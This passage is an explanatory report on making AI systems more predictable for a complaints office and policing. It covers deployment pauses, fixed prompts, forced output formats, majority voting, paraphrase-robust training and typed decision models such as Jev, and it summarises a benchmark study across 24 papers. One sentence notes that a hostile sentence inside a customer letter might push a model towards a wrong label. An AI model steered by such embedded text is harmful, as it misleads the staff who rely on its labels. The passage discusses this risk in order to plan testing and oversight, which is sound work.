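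Companies can design around technical rules. Wang and colleagues give the example of EU legislation on genetically modified crops, which targeted a particular laboratory technique. Seed producers turned to causing random mutations with chemicals and radiation, a method that may be at least as risky.

Relins and Birks recommend pausing operational use of general-purpose models in policing until researchers have methods for testing the models on particular police tasks and enough findings to describe how they behave. An independent body would decide when the evidence is sufficient, publish its reasoning, require new tests when a model changes and suspend approval if the evidence no longer holds. Relins and Birks want the evidence first because a police force will find it hard to give up a system once it has bought it, come to depend on it and promised savings.

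They also reject the compromise of allowing low-stakes uses. An incident summary may look like routine paperwork, but a supervisor may use it to decide whether to escalate a concern about someone's safety.

Relins and Birks say that each deployment must generate its own evidence under operational conditions. If so, the pause on operational deployment also prevents some of that evidence from being gathered. Police forces could get much of the evidence from shadow trials, in which the system summarises real cases while officers work only from the originals. Forces could then measure how often the summaries are wrong, but not how often officers who relied on them would notice the errors. Measuring that would eventually require some limited live use.

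The pause also singles out one technology, which Wang and colleagues' reasoning suggests is a problem. A rule against acting on any system's output until someone has measured its errors on the task at hand would also cover a narrow tool with an unknown error rate. In policing, such a rule might stop many of the same uses as the pause for now. In the complaints office, it would mean checking a few hundred summaries before anyone relied on them.

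## Does narrowing the task make the system more predictable?

A 300-letter test is useful only while clerks use the system the way the office tested it. Narrowing the task keeps their use closer to the test conditions and can make some errors impossible. The methods range from saving one good prompt to replacing the language model with a smaller tool, and each leaves some unpredictability.

### Fixed prompts and forced formats

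The simplest method is to write and test one prompt for each job, then let staff run it by clicking a button. Differences in how two clerks word a request then can't change their summaries, and neither clerk can forget to ask for deadlines. If the office also chooses a fixed, dated version of the model, the provider can't silently replace it but can still withdraw it.

Each customer's letter is also part of the prompt, and its wording will vary even if the instructions are saved. When Kostić and colleagues replaced words in the exam questions themselves with synonyms, accuracy fell. Random sampling and small differences between server batches can also still change the output.

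Developers can go further and force the output into a set format. Before the system draws each token, ordinary software removes every token that would break the format and rescales the remaining probabilities so they add up to one. The office could require a short form with an order number, a remedy (full refund, partial refund, replacement or none) and a yes or no for legal threats. The model then can't leave out a field, invent a fifth remedy or add text such as "Certainly!" before the form.

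A model that fills in a form can still enter the wrong remedy. A badly designed form can even cause errors. If the order number field doesn't allow "not stated", the model has to enter a number even when the letter doesn't contain one.

### Averaging over several prompts

Suppose the office marks letters as urgent or not urgent with three differently worded prompts and accepts the majority answer. If each prompt gets 10% of letters wrong and the errors are independent, the majority is wrong on only

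3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8% of letters.

In practice, the prompts' errors overlap. If all three prompts fail on the same 5% of letters, and each also fails independently on 5% of the rest, each prompt is still wrong about 10% of the time, but the majority vote is wrong 5.7% of the time. Voting reduces only the errors that depend on a prompt's wording, so the shared 5% remains.

If the office used only the prompt with the best average of the three, it would probably still fail on some letters that another prompt gets right. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026), a master's thesis from the University of Potsdam, found that across four models, one wording was rarely the best or the worst on every example. On average, 54% of the variability on individual examples came from how the particular wording and example combined.

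Taking a majority vote among three answers triples the cost, and it works only when a program can count matching answers. Three summaries that are worded differently have no majority, but the office could use voting to decide whether the letter contains a deadline.

### Training a model to ignore wording

Developers can also try to build this stability into the model. If the training material contains several wordings of the same instruction, each wording produces its own adjustments to the model's parameters (its internal numbers), and standard training averages them. Sadrieh found that for 57% of the parameters, at least two wordings produced adjustments in opposite directions. Averaging cancelled out about a fifth of the total adjustment.

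One of the thesis's two remedies, Prompt-TIES, discards the smallest adjustments, finds the prevailing direction for each parameter and averages only the adjustments in that direction. If three wordings produce adjustments of +0.4, +0.3 and −0.2 to a parameter, the ordinary average is about +0.17, while Prompt-TIES gives +0.35. The other remedy, Prompt-DARE, discards adjustments at random and scales up the rest, then finds the prevailing direction and averages in the same way.

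When training adjusted all of a model's parameters, these methods nearly halved the variance on individual examples, with little loss of accuracy. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so a typical swing of 10 points would shrink only to about 7. Simply training on many paraphrases raised accuracy more but didn't reliably make answers to individual examples more stable.

An office that rents a commercial model can't retrain it like this and depends on the provider to do so. A model unaffected by differences in wording would still guess at unstated requirements, though it would make the same guess for both clerks.

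### Fine-tuning and task-specific tools

Fine-tuning on the office's own letters addresses the unstated requirements. If staff have always filed complaints about long phone waits under "staff conduct", the labelled examples contain that rule even if nobody wrote it down. If the office fine-tunes an open model and runs it on its own computers, a provider also can't change the model. But the model can still write anything unless software restricts its output, and the examples don't prepare it for a new kind of complaint.

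Replacing the language model with a task-specific tool, such as the five-label sorter, removes the most unpredictability, because the tool has no instructions to reword and does not choose its output at random. It can still give a wrong label, and staff have to label the training examples first.

### Typed decision models

Typed decision models limit the answers to a fixed set without any labelling. The user supplies some text and a question with its possible answers. TypeSafe AI released the first such model, Jev, in September 2026. Piccolo and colleagues tested typed decision models on emotions.

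TypeSafe AI's *Introduction*, part of Jev's documentation, describes three types of question. A "Choice" selects an option from a list, a "Score" places the text on a scale, and a "Noul" gives the probability that a statement is true. The complaints office could use a Choice for the five categories, a Score for how upset the customer is, and a Noul for whether the letter threatens legal action.

The model answers each question separately, so adding one shouldn't affect the others. This would be an advantage over a long prompt, since Yang and colleagues found that language models met each requirement less often when a prompt listed many. TypeSafe AI advises users to ask only questions that a knowledgeable person could answer in a few seconds, and to combine the answers in ordinary code. To judge whether a complaint is serious, the office would ask the model whether anyone was hurt and whether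 the customer has written before, then add up points for each answer. If its priorities change, the office can change the points without rewriting a prompt.

*What is Jev?* (2026), a third-party explainer by Jevals, compares Jev with a language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, on a support request about failed payments. Gemini replied with a bulleted list that software would have to interpret. Jev returned "billing" with a probability of 0.97, "frustrated" with 0.66, and a 0.07 probability that the customer wanted a refund. Both systems gave the same four answers, so Jev's advantages in this case were its output format, its probabilities and its faster response.

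Almeida (2026), the founder of TypeSafe, writes in *Introducing System One Models and Jev* that the company's model never returns an answer of the wrong type and "can't hallucinate". The model writes no text, so it can't put an invented order number into a case file. But it can return "yes" when asked whether a letter contains a legal threat, even if the letter doesn't, and that error has much the same effect as an invented sentence in a summary.

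Botmonster Tech's *The Jev model writes no text and TypeSafe won't say how* (2026) reports that, by TypeSafe's own account, Jev also can't count, compare dates or do arithmetic. So it couldn't be trusted to work out from two dates that a washing machine came eleven days late, though a spreadsheet could. Users still need to watch for new versions. TypeSafe AI's *Jev*, posted within three months of the launch, announces version 1.14.0 and experimental features, such as image input, that the company doesn't yet vouch for in production.

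Competitors appeared within weeks. Willison (2026), in *llm-openai-decisions 0.1a0*, points out that OpenAI's product offers the same three types of question. OpenAI's guide *Decisions* describes them as checking conditions, selecting from fixed options and scoring against a rubric. According to OpenAI's *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API* (2026), the company built the product with GPT-6 Luna, a general-purpose model, for "questions with bounded answers".

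### A test on 24 published papers

The best evidence on these models comes from *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* (Šuppa and Kopčan, November 2026), which took 24 recent papers on language processing and replaced each paper's prediction method with Jev. Šuppa and Kopčan wrote the questions from the papers' definitions and kept the original test data and scoring. One paper had no comparable test set, which left 46 test sets from 23 papers.

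With only a prompt, Jev matched or beat the original method on 12 of the 46 test sets, counting a score up to half a point lower as a match. It did so on five of the six test sets with two labels and on none of the five with more than 300. The original method's training mattered most. Jev matched or beat the original method on only 4 of the 38 test sets where researchers had trained that method on the paper's own labelled data, but on all eight where they hadn't.

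The researchers chose 15 of the 24 papers as likely hard cases, so the 12 successes don't mean that a prompt is enough for a quarter of all classification tasks. They also couldn't tell from a task's description whether Jev would do well on it, so an office would have to test Jev on its own tasks.

Šuppa and Kopčan attribute 18 of the 34 shortfalls mainly to a labelling convention that the label's name doesn't state. In one collection of hateful posts, annotators used "Incitement to Violence" for posts that promoted hate groups or the supremacy of the writer's own group. They gave this label to 150 of the test posts, while Jev applied the name literally and gave it to 85. Products from OpenAI, Microsoft and the internet company Cloudflare also fell short on every one of these 18 test sets that the researchers ran them on.

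This explanation is plausible, but the count makes it look firmer than it is. A language model drafted the causes, and the author who checked them changed seven of the 34. When the researchers stated the conventions in Jev's questions, scores rose by an average of 2.5 points, compared with 14.4 points for fully optimised questions. Writing down the office's rule about phone waits would probably help, but might not be enough.

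The researchers then tested how much 500 labelled training examples would help on 13 tasks where Jev had fallen short. They measured the share of the gap that each method closed:

share closed = (new score − prompt-only score) / (original method's score − prompt-only score).

On a set of social-media posts labelled by the writer's stance, for example, Jev scored 60.7 with a prompt alone and 77.0 with optimised questions, while the original method scored 81.2. The optimised questions therefore closed 16.3 of the 20.5 points, or 80%. The medians across the 13 tasks were:

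| Method | Gap closed | Typical cost of building it |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusting Jev's probabilities | 23% | $0.04 |
| Optimised questions for Jev | 72% | $1.66 |
| Fine-tuned encoder | 59% | 0.37 hours on a graphics processor |
| Fine-tuned large model (Qwen3.8-27B) | 97% | 1.03 hours on a graphics processor |

To optimise the questions, a language model generates many variants, Jev answers them for the labelled examples, and a simple statistical model learns how much weight to give each answer. For the complaints office, the language model might generate "Does the customer mention waiting on the phone?", and the statistical model might learn that a yes points to "staff conduct". Jev doesn't need the office's rule, because the statistical model learns it from the labels.

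When the researchers pooled the results, leaving out one task where training was unstable, the optimised questions and the encoder were equivalent to within two points, so the gap between 72% and 59% overstates the difference. Optimising the questions also took 376 to 1,000 further labelled examples to choose between candidates, so "500 labels" understates how many were needed. Still, at most a few hours of fine-tuning brought a large model close to the performance of methods that researchers had often trained on far more data.

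Closed answers didn't make Jev perfectly repeatable either. When Šuppa and Kopčan sent identical requests twice, 173 of 6,324 labels (2.7%) changed. Almost all of these had low confidence, so an office that sent uncertain letters to a clerk would catch most of them. But confidence isn't always a reliable warning. On one set of requests to a digital assistant, the probability Jev assigned to the correct answer rounded to zero in 1.8% of cases.

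### Does a narrow package make a narrow system?

Relins and Birks would still class most of these arrangements as general-purpose. They argue that the category has to depend on "the model, not the wrapper", so OpenAI's decision product is general-purpose because GPT-6 Luna is. When assessing the safety of a chain of software, they would likewise treat the whole chain as general-purpose if a general-purpose model performs any step, such as extracting a date that a later program uses.

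If the system must answer a fixed question with one of five permitted answers, the office can test it on labelled letters, like any other classifier. Šuppa and Kopčan tested Jev in a similar way, using test sets that other researchers had built for task-specific methods.

The reply is right about measurement, because Relins and Birks' objection that free text has no agreed standard of correctness doesn't apply to five labels with written definitions. Their rule is also hard to apply to Jev, because TypeSafe hasn't published enough for outsiders to know what the model was developed from. Cloudflare discloses that its model, Clef, is a further-trained version of Qwen3.8-27B, a general-purpose model. Yet when results were sorted into three groups (matching the original method, falling somewhat short or falling well short), Clef and Jev landed in the same group on 39 of the 45 test sets that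 both attempted. A rule based on what a model was developed from could therefore treat two products differently even though they perform similarly.

But Relins and Birks are right that packaging a general-purpose model as a narrow tool doesn't change what is inside. When the researchers read the answer probabilities directly from the original Qwen model, using the optimised questions, it scored only 1.7 points below Clef at the median. Most of Clef's ability evidently came from the general-purpose model, and its blind spots probably did too. A hostile sentence in a letter might still push such a model towards the wrong label.

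Errors add up when a task is split into a chain of steps. If three steps each handle 97% of letters correctly and fail independently, the chain handles only about 91% correctly. The office therefore needs to test the whole chain as well as each step.

The biggest weakness of the reply is that it holds only while the question stays fixed. A manager can replace "Which category does this complaint belong to?" with "Is this customer worth keeping?" in under a minute, and the system will still return a probability, though nobody has tested its accuracy on the new question. A typed decision model limits the possible answers but lets users change the task, whereas the old sorter fixes both. The office therefore has to decide who may change the questions and require a new test after each change.

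Relins and Birks also recommend that agencies choose a narrow tool wherever one is viable, and record their reasons when they don't. They concede that a narrow tool often isn't viable, because the data are missing, the task is too new or the cost is too high. The 24-paper study supports their preference for offices that already have good labels, since the trained methods beat a prompted Jev on 34 of 38 test sets. The case for a narrow tool is weaker in an office whose complaints change often, because Piccolo and colleagues' encoders did much worse than a prompted model on data unlike their training examples.

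### Redesigning the complaints office

Of the office's four tasks, only sorting can be fully limited to a fixed set of answers. The office could start with a typed question that defines each of the five categories and adds "none of these", and send any letter with a low confidence score to a clerk. Using a confidence threshold won't work for every task. In the study, Jev was less accurate overall than the original method on six test sets. On three of them, it matched the original method's accuracy in most trials when it answered only high-confidence cases, which made up 41% to 87% of the total. On the other three, which involved ranking 737 cyberattack techniques, no threshold was good enough.

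Meanwhile, staff could label a random sample of letters each month without seeing the system's answer, so that it doesn't influence them. After a year or so, the office would have enough examples to train its own sorter and compare it with the current system.

Part of a summary can be replaced by questions with a short list of answers, such as whether the customer's letter sets a deadline, which remedy the customer wants and whether the customer threatens legal action. If the system answers these on a form, a deadline it misses becomes a wrong "no" that the office can count. The form can also include the customer's exact words, which a program can check against the letter. The sentence or two about what happened must stay as free text, because nobody can list in advance everything that might go wrong with a washing machine.

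A translation has to be free text, but the office can still narrow the task by using a dedicated translation system, which takes no instructions that it could misinterpret. It can still mistranslate. To catch errors, the office could have an AI system answer the same closed questions about the Polish letter and the English translation. If only the Polish version appears to contain a legal threat, a Polish speaker should look at the letter. The office would need to test this check first, because Šuppa and Kopčan used only English texts.

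Editing includes both correcting spelling and grammar and turning rough notes into a reply. For corrections, the model only needs to list replacements for the clerk to approve. For a reply, it needs to write free text, but not the parts that commit the office to something. The model can write just the apology and the account of the delay, and software can then insert the refund amount from the case record and the description of the refund policy from a set of approved paragraphs. The clerk reads the whole letter before it goes out, because the apology might also promise something.
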